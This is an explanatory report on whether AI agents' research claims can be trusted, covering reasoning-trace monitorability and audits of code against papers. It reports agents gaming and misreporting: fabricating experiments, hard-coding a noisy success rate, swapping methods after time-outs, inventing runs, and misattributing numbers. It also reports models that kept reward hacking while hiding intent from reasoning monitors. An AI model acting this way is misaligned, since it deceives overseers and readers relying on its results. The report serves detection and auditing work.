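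There is also a dispute over whether the hint test measures faithfulness at all. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that it confuses an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A network computes many things at once and the trace is a single sequence of words, so some omissions are inevitable. Many traces that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. They also found that models mention the hint much more often with a larger reasoning budget.

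This is a fair objection to calling such a trace false, but it is less useful for deciding whether to believe a result. If the leaf agent had found the test answers in a file and used them, a trace that was accurate about the rest of its reasoning would still omit the fact the reader needed.

### What researchers disagree about

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) take the most sceptical position in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, arguing that a written chain of thought is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability, meaning a reliable account of how the model reached its output. About a quarter of the recent chain-of-thought papers they surveyed presented it as a way to interpret the model, a practice they object to. They think a convincing trace can do harm, because a doctor or judge who reads a plausible rationale may stop looking for the real cause. They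 want researchers to check traces against the model's computation, for example by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

The evaluation organisation METR replied to this line of research in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR accepts that not everything in a trace should be taken at face value, but asks the narrower question of whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. It treats the trace more as a scratchpad that the model uses for remembering and planning than as an account of its reasoning. A reader can learn a lot from an engineer's scratchpad even though the engineer never meant it as an explanation.

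In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group of about 40 researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argue for monitoring models' reasoning traces. They say traces can reveal misbehaviour because a model may have to write down its steps on hard tasks, and often does so even when it doesn't have to. They call this opportunity fragile because changes in training or network design could remove it, and they urge developers to track whether it is disappearing.

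These positions are more compatible than their titles suggest because they address different questions. Barez and colleagues ask whether a trace explains an output, while METR and Korbak and colleagues ask whether someone reading the trace would catch a problem. A trace that fails to explain an output can still contain a sentence that reveals a problem. They do disagree about how often a model can make an important decision without any sign of it in the trace, which depends on how much the model can do without writing.

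### Why hard tasks make traces more reliable

The network has a limited number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. Researchers call this limit the model's depth (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Adding 36 and 59 fits within it, but a problem with fifty steps, each depending on the one before, may not. The model gets around the limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. If the answer requires those written results, the trace has to contain them in some form, and a reader may be able to find them.

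METR tested this by replacing the original hints, which the model could use at a glance, with hints it first had to decode through a calculation too long to do without writing out the steps. The models' traces then almost always showed that they were using the hint. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguish reasoning that the model needs for its answer from reasoning that rationalises an answer it could have given anyway.

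The difficulty that matters is how hard it is for the model to do what the reader wants to detect. In an apparent exception, both models in Anthropic's experiment acknowledged hints less often on the harder of its two sets of questions. But a harder question doesn't make the hint harder to use. The model could still copy the hinted answer without writing out any steps, and it had more reason to when it couldn't solve the question.

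The leaf agent's trace is likely to show how it planned a complicated change to the training script. It is much less likely to show that a comment suggested the filter, or that the agent preferred the test set with the better score, because a network can make either choice within a single pass.

Models are also becoming able to do more in a single pass. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The researchers tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra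 solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier models.

Those times are estimates of difficulty, and competition problems differ from research decisions. Still, a student would notice in less than 40 minutes that most of the diseased leaves are lying on grey cardboard. A model with this ability could take such a fact into account, or decide to ignore it, without writing anything down.

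The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models omit content in ordinary use, without such instructions. The result shows that an agent's trace can lack content because the agent was told to omit it, so a reader needs to see the agent's instructions as well as its trace.

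Changes to the network's design could hide more of the reasoning. In early September 2026, a press report claimed that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, a technique that runs the same layers several times before producing each token. More repetitions let the model take more reasoning steps in sequence without writing them down. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes researchers' fear that this was a step towards models with opaque reasoning.

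OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the longest chain of sequential computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, Pachocki conceded that monitoring reasoning is fragile and getting harder, but denied that the network's design was the cause. If he is right, traces from such models may still be informative, but the limit on sequential computation that makes them so is less reassuring than it was in 2025.

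### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

Training can also make traces less informative while the model's behaviour gets worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described an accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google had meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, or reward hacking, but the penalty mistakenly also covered what the model wrote in its reasoning.

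Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

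Anyone judging the run by its traces would have concluded that the shortcuts were disappearing. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. On that assumption, the number the model took silently rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned openly fell only from 89 to about 80. This drop is much smaller than 61%, presumably because the 61% is the drop in words, and a model can mention a shortcut once instead of several times.

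In a comparable run, Google did not apply the penalty to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty was responsible. The evidence is limited because it comes from only two runs, and the signs of hacking in the solutions are an indirect measure. But OpenAI had already seen the same pattern in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), where Baker, Huizinga and colleagues deliberately penalised a model for writing about its hacks, and it kept hacking while hiding its intent.

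*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Someone who relies on a trace therefore needs to know whether the model's reasoning was penalised during training, which the trace can't show. A developer's statement that it was not penalised is worth looking for, but an outsider can't easily check it, and the Google case shows that a developer can break its own rule unintentionally.

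### People have the same problem

People are also poor at reporting what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their behaviour after something had demonstrably affected it. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

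Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older study that is much like a hint experiment. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, as if by accident. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third acknowledged the hint. One solver, a psychology professor, described having pictured monkeys swinging through trees.

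The psychologists concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a general theory of why people behave that way, rather than by observing their own mental processes. The shoppers mentioned the knit and the sheerness because those are good reasons to choose stockings. Similarly, when Claude said it carried the one, it gave a good general theory of how people add.

The comparison with people suggests which of an agent's reports to prefer, though it is no reason to trust agents more. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people are more reliable when they say aloud what they are attending to during a task than when someone asks them afterwards to explain what they did. A reasoning trace is more like thinking aloud, and a reason in a worklog is more like an explanation given afterwards. An agent's trace is also preferable because it was part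 of the input that produced the next action, and the worklog entry was not.

A laboratory can also rerun an agent from the same starting point, which Maier could not do with his subjects because each could meet the problem for the first time only once. It can restore the files to their earlier state, delete the student's comment, and run the agent twenty times. If the agent tries a texture filter in 15 of 20 runs with the comment and in 2 of 20 without it, the comment was probably a large part of the reason, whatever the trace contains. This takes more work than asking the agent why it chose the filter, but it gives much better evidence.

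### What a trace can add to a scientific claim

A trace is most useful when it contains something that counts against the report. Suppose the leaf agent wrote, before its final run, "most of the diseased photos have the same grey background, the filter may be picking that up, but accuracy is good so continue", then attributed the gain to leaf texture in its report and didn't mention backgrounds. The execution log would show the score and the files, but not that the agent had noticed the problem. A reader with the trace would know that the omission wasn't simple ignorance, and would know which test to run next.

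Such a sentence still does not prove that the agent meant to deceive anyone, because compaction may have removed it from the input before the agent wrote the report. To show that the agent had the warning available, the reader has to check that it was still in the input at that point, or that the agent repeated it later. The sentence also does not prove that the cardboard caused the gain, because the agent's suspicion could be wrong.

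Traces can also help to date an idea. A paper may present a result as the test of a prediction that the agent thought of only after seeing the score. If the software timestamped each passage of reasoning, a reader can check whether the hypothesis about leaf surfaces appears before the run or only after "accuracy 0.881". If it appears before the run, that is good evidence that the agent had the idea in advance, even if the idea came from the comment in the old script.

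Reassuring statements in the reasoning deserve much less weight. A statement like "The split looks clean" still has to be backed by a command in the log. A trace that mentions no problems is even weaker evidence, because the models in the hint experiments often left out what had influenced them. The same is true of reasoning that a company publishes alongside a famous discovery, and in that case someone may also have chosen which passages to release.

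A laboratory has to arrange to collect this evidence before the work starts. It can use a model that exposes its raw reasoning and save each passage, with a timestamp, in the protected execution log along with the agent's instructions. If only summaries of the reasoning are available, a warning in one is still worth following up, but the absence of a warning is almost no evidence that the agent saw no flaw.

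## Comparing the stated method with the code

A second laboratory trying to repeat the leaf experiment would start from the stated method, which can be wrong even when the worklog is accurate. A reader can check the method by comparing it with the code. This takes more skill than checking a worklog, because the reader has to understand what the code does, but it requires only the paper and the published code, not the agent's log or reasoning.

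### From a claim to a verdict

In *FabScore* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues automated this comparison for machine learning papers written by AI. A coding agent does the audit in four stages, which a person could also follow by hand.

The auditor first extracts the claims. FabScore extracts every number in the results tables, every figure, and any number in the results text that isn't already in the tables. It skips remarks too vague to check, such as "significant improvement", and settings the agent chose rather than measured, such as the number of passes through the training data. From the leaf report it would extract 84.0% and 88.1%. The settings still matter, because 88.1% is a claim about a particular experiment. To verify it, the auditor has to check that the code runs the experiment the report describes.

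The second stage is static analysis, or reading the code without running it. Suppose the leaf report describes a texture filter, and the code contains a function called "texture_filter". The auditor has to follow the training script from its first line to see whether it ever calls that function, which photographs it loads, and how it computes accuracy. Checking names alone is quicker but much weaker, because a filter that exists in the code but never runs would pass. Wang and colleagues, who built the note-retrieval system for agents, ran an automatic check that every function named in their system's report appeared in the source files and that the settings matched. They point out that this does not replace an audit of each claim.

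The auditor can settle many claims by reading. For the rest, the auditor runs the code in the third stage, using the smallest command that could settle the claim and leaving the source files unchanged. If a file of intermediate results is missing, the auditor first tries to regenerate it with the paper's own scripts. In the final stage, the auditor gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | What the auditor might find for the leaf classifier |
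|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, or a run of it, supports the claim | The script applies the filter and gives 88.1% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper | The script generates artificial leaves instead of loading photographs |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | The script never calls the filter |
| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match the paper, but the number does not | The script gives 85.2%, or 88.1% belongs to another run |
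| No code files | There is no relevant code or output | The folder contains no training script |
| Insufficient evidence | There is relevant material, but too little to decide | A file of scores survives without the script that produced it |

The last two verdicts mean that a claim is unverifiable. FabScore never counts missing code as fabrication, because a fabrication verdict requires code or output that contradicts the paper. The verdict doesn't imply intent, so an agent that misread its own script would get the same verdict as one that invented a number.

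A claim can fail in several ways at once, so FabScore assigns it to the first category that applies: data fabrication, experiment fabrication, then result fabrication. This is the order in which the work happens. In one conference paper, the AI author reported a 15–30% relative improvement on real datasets. The code contained a fixed list of scores, labelled by method, and the comment "For demonstration, creating synthetic data", but no comparison on real datasets. Both the data and the procedure were wrong, but the claim counts only as data fabrication. The rule avoids counting one claim twice, but it understates how often the procedure was wrong.

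### A success rate that nobody measured

Another conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for its new method. It defined the success rate as the share of episodes, or attempts at a task, in which the system reached its goal within a limited number of steps. Chen and colleagues' auditor found that the evaluation script added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 instead of counting successful episodes.

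The noise makes the number more convincing because a reader would take ± 4.5 for the normal variation between runs. Someone who tried the most obvious check, rerunning the script, would get another figure near 85% and might conclude that the result had held up. Reading the few lines that compute the score would reveal the problem.

### How often the code contradicts the paper

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 AI-written papers that came with code, and extracted 6,978 claims. They verified 50.0% of the claims, found 21.2% to be fabricated, and could not verify the other 28.8%. Most of the fabrications were experiment fabrications, in which the code ran a different experiment from the one described in the paper. These made up 16.8% of all claims, compared with 3.0% for result fabrications and 1.4% for data fabrications.

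The papers came from three automated research systems and from Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with an AI as the main author.

| Source | Papers | Claims verified | Claims unverifiable | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
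| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 81.5% |

The conference papers did worst even though people had helped with them. This may be partly because they contained more claims. An accepted paper had about 90 claims on average, compared with 18 for an MLR-Agent paper, so it had many more chances to contain at least one fabrication. The AI Scientist also had an easier task, because it worked from fixed datasets and edited code that people had written.

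Acceptance by the conference was little evidence that a paper was free of fabrication, since 16 of the 27 accepted papers contained one. The true number may be higher, because more than two-thirds of the claims in the accepted papers could not be checked. The conference's AI reviewers had questioned only 13.8% of the fabricated claims in the affected papers.

FARS, the newest of the systems, had three affected papers out of 30, a far better result than the others, but people who examined more of its work found more problems. *FARS* (2026) describes how its developers recruited experienced reviewers and gave them the code, experiment logs and raw output behind each paper. The reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers (27.9%). Their definition was wider than FabScore's and included invented citations and serious flaws in experimental design, so the two rates don't conflict. But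 some of the problems were the kind FabScore counts. In 22 of the 282 reviews, the reviewer believed the agent had made up methods or baselines (the older methods used for comparison), and in 20 of those the reviewer recorded a formal violation.

### Why precision was easier to measure than recall

An auditor can raise a false alarm or miss a fabrication. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of fabrications that the auditor catches.

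To measure precision, six researchers checked FabScore's alarms on 30 of the papers. Two of them judged each alarm independently, then agreed on a verdict. Chen and colleagues tried two coding agents as the auditor. With Claude Code, 142 of 144 alarms were correct (98.6% precision), and with Codex, 270 of 337 (80.1%). Most of Codex's errors came from treating thin evidence as a contradiction, which the rule about missing code should prevent.

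The researchers did not measure recall because they judged it too laborious to find every fabrication in the 30 papers themselves, including those that neither auditor had noticed. But the two precision tests used the same papers, so their results can be compared. People confirmed 270 fabrications found by Codex and 142 found by Claude Code. If both auditors divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code missed at least 128 real fabrications, and its recall was at most 53%.

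Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the full study because they wanted few false accusations, so their figure of 21.2% is more likely too low than too high. A reader screening a paper before relying on it might reasonably accept some false alarms to miss less.

### Why the code departs from the method

Missing data is one cause of mismatches between the stated method and the code. When an agent can't find or download a dataset, it may generate artificial data so the rest of the program can run. This accounted for 64.6% of the data fabrications that FabScore found. The agent then describes the planned dataset in its paper, because nothing in the writing stage requires it to check which file the code loaded.

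The most common problem among the 1,174 experiment fabrications was a fixed or simulated value in place of part of the experiment (44.6%), followed by a formula or metric that the agent had implemented wrongly (24.0%). Chen and colleagues think that agents propose methods too complex for them to build and then take shortcuts. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the finished code, and a Claude model, rather than people, classified the causes.

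Trehan and Chopra (2026) give a closer view in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* because they watched the agents work. They tried four times to take a machine learning idea to a finished paper, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing most of the planning and Claude Code writing and running the experiments. Three attempts failed, and Agents4Science accepted a paper from the fourth.

In one failed attempt, the plan combined a search through possible actions with a model that predicts how the environment will respond to them. Training was so slow that the run hit its time limits after only 1% of its steps. The agent treated the slowness as an error and rewrote the script around a simpler, standard method, which it described as "vastly more efficient". The new script would run, but it no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. They saw it after time-outs and in long tasks with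 many parts, where the agent would replace a difficult part with an easier one or switch to a small test version.

Long tasks also caused mismatches because the coding agent lost track of earlier decisions as the project grew. It made up its own settings instead of looking them up in the plan. It also misremembered functions it had written at the start, which led to mismatched metric calculations. When another agent judged the experiments, it tended to read the coding agent's summaries rather than the raw logs and reported success despite obvious failures, so a coding error could reach the paper.

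Four attempts are too few to establish how common any of this is, and agents have become much better at long tasks since. The account is most useful as a guide to where to look. A reader who finds a time-out or a crash in the execution log should compare the code before and after it, because an agent is likely to have swapped the planned method for an easier one at that point.

### Auditing a finished paper or a run in progress

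*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, which gives a verdict on a paper's whole repository of code and files, rather than on each number as FabScore does. ReAgent turns the paper's claims into a structured list of components, datasets, settings and results, and looks for each in the code. It then runs the experiments, and is allowed to fix a broken file path but not to change the method.

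Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on the output of AutoSOTA, an automated system that had released 188 repositories. They excluded 92, mostly because a dataset or a trained model was unavailable. To establish the right answers, people audited the other 96, with Claude models suggesting possible problems, and found a mismatch between paper and code in 28.

ReAgent's verdict from reading the code was right for 78.1% of the repositories, only modestly better than the 70.8% an auditor would get by passing every repository. The published rates imply that ReAgent caught 23 of the 28 mismatches and raised 16 false alarms, so about 59% of its flags were correct. It was more accurate, at 90.6%, in judging whether a run supported the reported results. Both verdicts were right for 70.8% of repositories, twice the rate for Codex working without ReAgent's procedure.

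In eight of the 33 repositories whose code reproduced the reported numbers, the code departed from the stated method. One AutoSOTA report attributed a lower error in estimating treatment effects to a particular way of adding features to the data. The code ran and the error had fallen, but the program used a different technique. Rerunning the code would not have revealed any of the eight mismatches, but ReAgent caught seven by reading it.

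ReAgent also distinguishes a result that contradicts the paper from an experiment it could not fully run. For one image-processing paper, it obtained a quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, probably saved by mistake, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the experiment. It recorded the result as blocked rather than mismatched.

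Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a system called ABE-Ralph in *Beyond Execution*. It has an agent reproduce a known paper and fixes the method in a contract before there is any work to audit. The contract lists the parts the program must contain, the minimum amount of data, the comparisons and the measure of success. If the program runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink the images from 256 to 64 pixels a side, because that would change the experiment.

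ABE-Ralph then makes three checks. It compares the new numbers with the original ones, looks in the code for the required parts, and compares the code and logs with the paper's logic to catch shortcuts such as a fixed score. Of 30 runs, 13 passed every check without a shortcut. Of the other 17, 16 stopped before finishing the planned experiments. The agent quietly weakened the procedure in six of the 17 and replaced the core of the method in five. One of those five was supposed to build a system that finds relevant documents and writes an answer from them. The part that writes answers would not compile, so the agent substituted a lookup that matched exact strings, and the scores still came out right.

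Yu and colleagues switched off the checks one at a time. Removing the comparison of numbers lowered the system's overall score by only 0.7 points, while removing the check on logic lowered it by 5.5. This fits the string lookup case, where nothing looked wrong in the numbers. But the overall score measures the quality of the reproductions. Yu and colleagues don't compare ABE-Ralph's alarms with human judgements in their main results, so we can't compare its precision or recall with ReAgent's.

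The two systems suit different situations. ABE-Ralph needs a known method and control over the agent from the start, so it would help a laboratory that runs its own agents. ReAgent suits a reader who receives a finished paper and can't impose a contract afterwards. Both comparisons need a fixed description of the method. If an agent can revise the plan after seeing what the code does, it can make the plan match the code without having done the experiment it originally planned.

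### Papers by people diverge from their code too

Chen and colleagues did not run FabScore on papers by human researchers, so their 21.2% isn't evidence that agents are worse than people. Human papers have the same problem. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 discrepancies between code and text from 72 published papers, drawn from reproduction reports and from complaints that users posted alongside the code. In one, the paper's formula scales and shifts values inside a network, but the code first squeezes both the scale and the shift into the range from 0 to 1, which the formula doesn't include.

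Slightly more than half of the 92 were differences like this one, where the code does something other than what the paper describes. In the rest, either the code omitted a step that the paper describes or the paper omitted an important step in the code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded ordinary bugs and settings that a user can easily change. They stress that the causes are often innocent. One person may write the code and another the paper, someone may simplify a description to make it readable, or the code may change after publication.

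Because they collected known discrepancies, their dataset doesn't show how common the problem is. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited 20 papers from two leading machine learning conferences and found 45 valid discrepancies, more than two per paper. The papers weren't a random sample, so this is only a rough indication, and many discrepancies of this kind would leave the conclusions intact. Still, the rate is a reason not to treat every mismatch in an agent's paper as a sign that the agent invented something. A mismatch matters if it affects the claim. A slightly different formula inside the leaf classifier might not affect it, but reporting a score that the program never computed always does.

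The same dataset is a good test of auditors, because people had already found the discrepancies. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 language models each paper with its code, and the best two found 46.7% of the discrepancies. The researchers consider missed discrepancies worse than false alarms, since a person can dismiss a false alarm but has no reason to recheck a paper that an auditor has passed.

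The models had the most trouble with steps that were in the code but not in the paper. An auditor can check each statement in a paper against the code, but to find an important omission it has to recognise the few details that matter among the many that no paper would mention. In the leaf example, if the agent's report left out the increase from 10 to 30 passes, an auditor that only checked the report's statements against the code would miss it.

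Liu and colleagues had some agents start from the paper and look for the matching code, and others start from the code and look for the matching description. Further steps removed trivial differences and cases where an agent had read too much into a vague sentence. With GPT-5.4, this method found 80.4% of the SciCoQA discrepancies, compared with 58.7% for a single agent, and 93.7% of the discrepancies it flagged were real. A person checking a paper by hand can copy the approach by reading the training script line by line and noting whether the paper mentions each choice that could change the score.

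### Code that matches but may never have run

Even if the leaf laboratory's code applies the filter, trains the classifier five times and averages the scores, exactly as the report describes, the agent might never have run it. It could have written the script, guessed that the filter would add about four points, and put 88.1% in the report.

Language models sometimes report runs that never happened. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search of models' answers for claims that a machine had run a computation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 answers, and two automated judges separated claims of a finished run from honest statements, such as a plan to run a program. Two experts then read the ten remaining answers, along with the code and its real output, and confirmed that all ten described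 invented runs. The search relied on particular wordings, so it probably missed other invented runs and can't show how common they are.

Running the code now could show that it can produce the reported number, but only a record of the original run can show where that number came from. If the leaf script gives 88.1%, the agent may still have got its own figure in some other way. If the script gives 85%, the agent may have invented 88.1%, or it may have used an earlier version of the script or a luckier random seed. A "verified" verdict from FabScore leaves the same doubt, and it doesn't guarantee that the auditor ran anything, because reading the code is sometimes enough to earn that verdict.

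## Tracing each reported number to its run

If the files from the original run still exist, a reader can search them for the reported number. A match is only weak evidence for the reported result, because a results folder holds many numbers and the matching one may measure something else.

Suppose the leaf laboratory wants to know whether its new classifier works on other people's photographs. The agent reports a mean accuracy of 0.842 over five random seeds on photographs from a second grower. A search of the results folder finds 0.842 twice.

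| Run | Photographs | Seed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The laboratory's own | 1 | 0.842 |
| 11 | Second grower's | 1 | 0.781 |
| 12 | Second grower's | 2 | 0.842 |
| 13 | Second grower's | 3 | 0.790 |
| 14 | Second grower's | 4 | 0.776 |
| 15 | Second grower's | 5 | 0.786 |

Neither match supports the reported number. Run 4 used the wrong photographs, and run 12 is a single seed, the best-scoring of five that average 0.795. This error is a misattribution, in which the number exists in the files but belongs to another experiment, metric or run.

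A reported number can also match a logged score by coincidence. If a training script records the accuracy after each of 30 passes, seven runs produce 210 scores. If each score is equally likely to be any of the 100 three-decimal values from 0.800 to 0.899, a given value has about an 88% chance of appearing at least once.

### How often agents misattribute numbers

The best evidence comes from a benchmark that released its agents' working files. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents fifteen open research problems, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The problems came from scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, who each proposed an unpublished follow-up to their own work. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with code and execution logs. The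 instructions required every number in the new paper to trace to a log entry.

A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then audited each submission four times for integrity. A submission had to meet every criterion to pass, and only 21 of the 135 did. GPT-6 Astra itself had produced eleven of these, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. In 85 of the 114 failures, GPT-6 Astra found reported numbers that contradicted the evidence.

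That finding doesn't show whether the agents had invented the numbers or mixed them up. To find out, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) went back to the released files in *Beyond fabrication*. They first broke the audit down by criterion and found that submissions failed 38% of the checks on whether numbers could be traced, 52% of the checks on whether the paper matched the code, and only 1% of the checks for results written directly into the code. In many failures, the paper's claim was close to what the agent had done. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

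The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files only as values for something else, and six had no source there. After correcting for the sample's extra share of a kind of claim likely to be traceable, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers appeared in the files only as values for something else.

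| Reported in the paper | What the matching value in the files was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline, 0.99920 |
| An error of 0.144 for a control | An error of 0.1437 for a different version of the model |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

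In another case, an agent reported a single seed's result as the mean of three, much like the leaf agent.

The researchers conclude that the typical agent did the work and then attached some of its results to the wrong thing. The baseline and standard deviation examples support this, because the values agree closely and come from related experiments. The timer reading is much less convincing. When the researchers slightly altered reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. A number an agent invented would probably match something too, and an annotator could label it "wrong source". The 81% is therefore good evidence that unsupported numbers usually appear in the files, but weaker evidence that the agents took them from there.

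The six numbers without a source are also ambiguous, because an agent may have calculated a value while writing and never saved it, or quoted it from an earlier paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore don't call any of them fabricated. They use that word only for numbers that nobody produced, whereas FabScore also counts a number taken from another run as result fabrication.

Agents make the same mistake outside science. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents 540 questions about company filings. One question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which it had copied correctly from a filing, but that was one firm's holding, and the whole group held 2,854,645.

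Errors like this made up 68% to 82% of each agent's failing claims. The definition is broad because it also covers correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, but with most of those cases excluded, the share was still 54% to 72%. On questions about groups, about 91% of claims matched the digits in the source, but fewer than half referred to the right holding.

### How a program can trace a number

On the research papers, a search for the value alone wrongly accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' two samples and 95% in the other. They built a checker that also tests whether the matching entry describes the same thing as the sentence in the paper. It uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time, and it works in five steps.

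1. **Collect the claims.** The checker takes every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. With each number it keeps the surrounding words or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. **Index the evidence.** It reads only result files that programs wrote, such as logs and tables of scores. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in a worklog isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
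3. **Match the value.** An entry matches if it rounds to the reported number, so 0.8417 matches 0.842. For percentages, 0.0804 also matches 8.04%. The checker then sets aside matches from large dumps of raw data, which are unlikely to be the source of a summary figure.
4. **Compare the context.** It scores how many words the claim shares with the entry's labels and file name.
5. **Try decoys.** It repeats the scoring with slightly different numbers in place of the real one, to see whether they fit just as well.

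The context score is:

shared words ÷ √(different words in both contexts together × words in the claim's context)

Suppose the sentence containing 0.842 has eight relevant words, the entry has six, and they share four. That makes ten different words in total, so the score is 4 ÷ √(10 × 8), or 0.45. An entry of the same length that shares only one word scores 1 ÷ √(13 × 8), or about 0.10. The checker requires at least 0.12, so it would accept the first entry and reject the second. Including the total number of different words in the formula lowers the score of entries with long, general labels, which would otherwise match almost any sentence.

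The decoys for 0.842 are the ten other values from 0.832 to 0.852 in steps of 0.002. The checker scores each one as if the paper had reported it, and certifies the claim only if 0.842 scores better than all ten. If the folder also contains 0.844 with nearly the same labels, that decoy may tie with 0.842. The labels then can't show which entry the sentence refers to, and the claim stays uncertified.

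Two claims from the benchmark show the difference this makes. One paper stated that a measure of quantum entanglement rose to 0.8749 bits. The best match was 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper gave 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11. The checker did not certify the claim, and the annotator also judged the source to be wrong.

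The researchers fixed the rules before they labelled any claims. Of the 85 labelled claims that the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. On submissions not used to develop the checker, 27 of 29 were traceable. But the checker certified only 23% of all claims, after correction for the sampling.

Comparing the context did the most to separate right sources from wrong ones, raising the share of accepted claims that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoys did not raise that share further, but they cut the share of deliberately altered values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. They would matter most if an agent had invented a number that happened to match a plausible entry.

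The leaf agent's error could still pass the check. "Second grower", "seed" and "accuracy" all appear in the labels for run 12, so that entry would score well as a source for the average over five seeds. A person who opened the file would immediately see that it contained only one run. The entry the checker found is worth opening for the few numbers that matter most, even when the claim is certified.

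Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the annotators had seen. It recognised 95% of the traceable claims, more than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 claims with a wrong source, while the checker accepted seven of all 53 unsupported claims. Among the claims that nobody had used for tuning, both methods accepted the same 52, and 51 of these were traceable. The researchers suggest letting the checker certify the claims it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

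### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

In the sample from fresh submissions, an estimated 57% of the claims that the checker did not certify were traceable. At that rate and 23% coverage, the checker would leave 77 of a paper's 100 numerical claims uncertified, and about 44 of those would be traceable. A reader who treated all 77 as false would be wrong about most of them.

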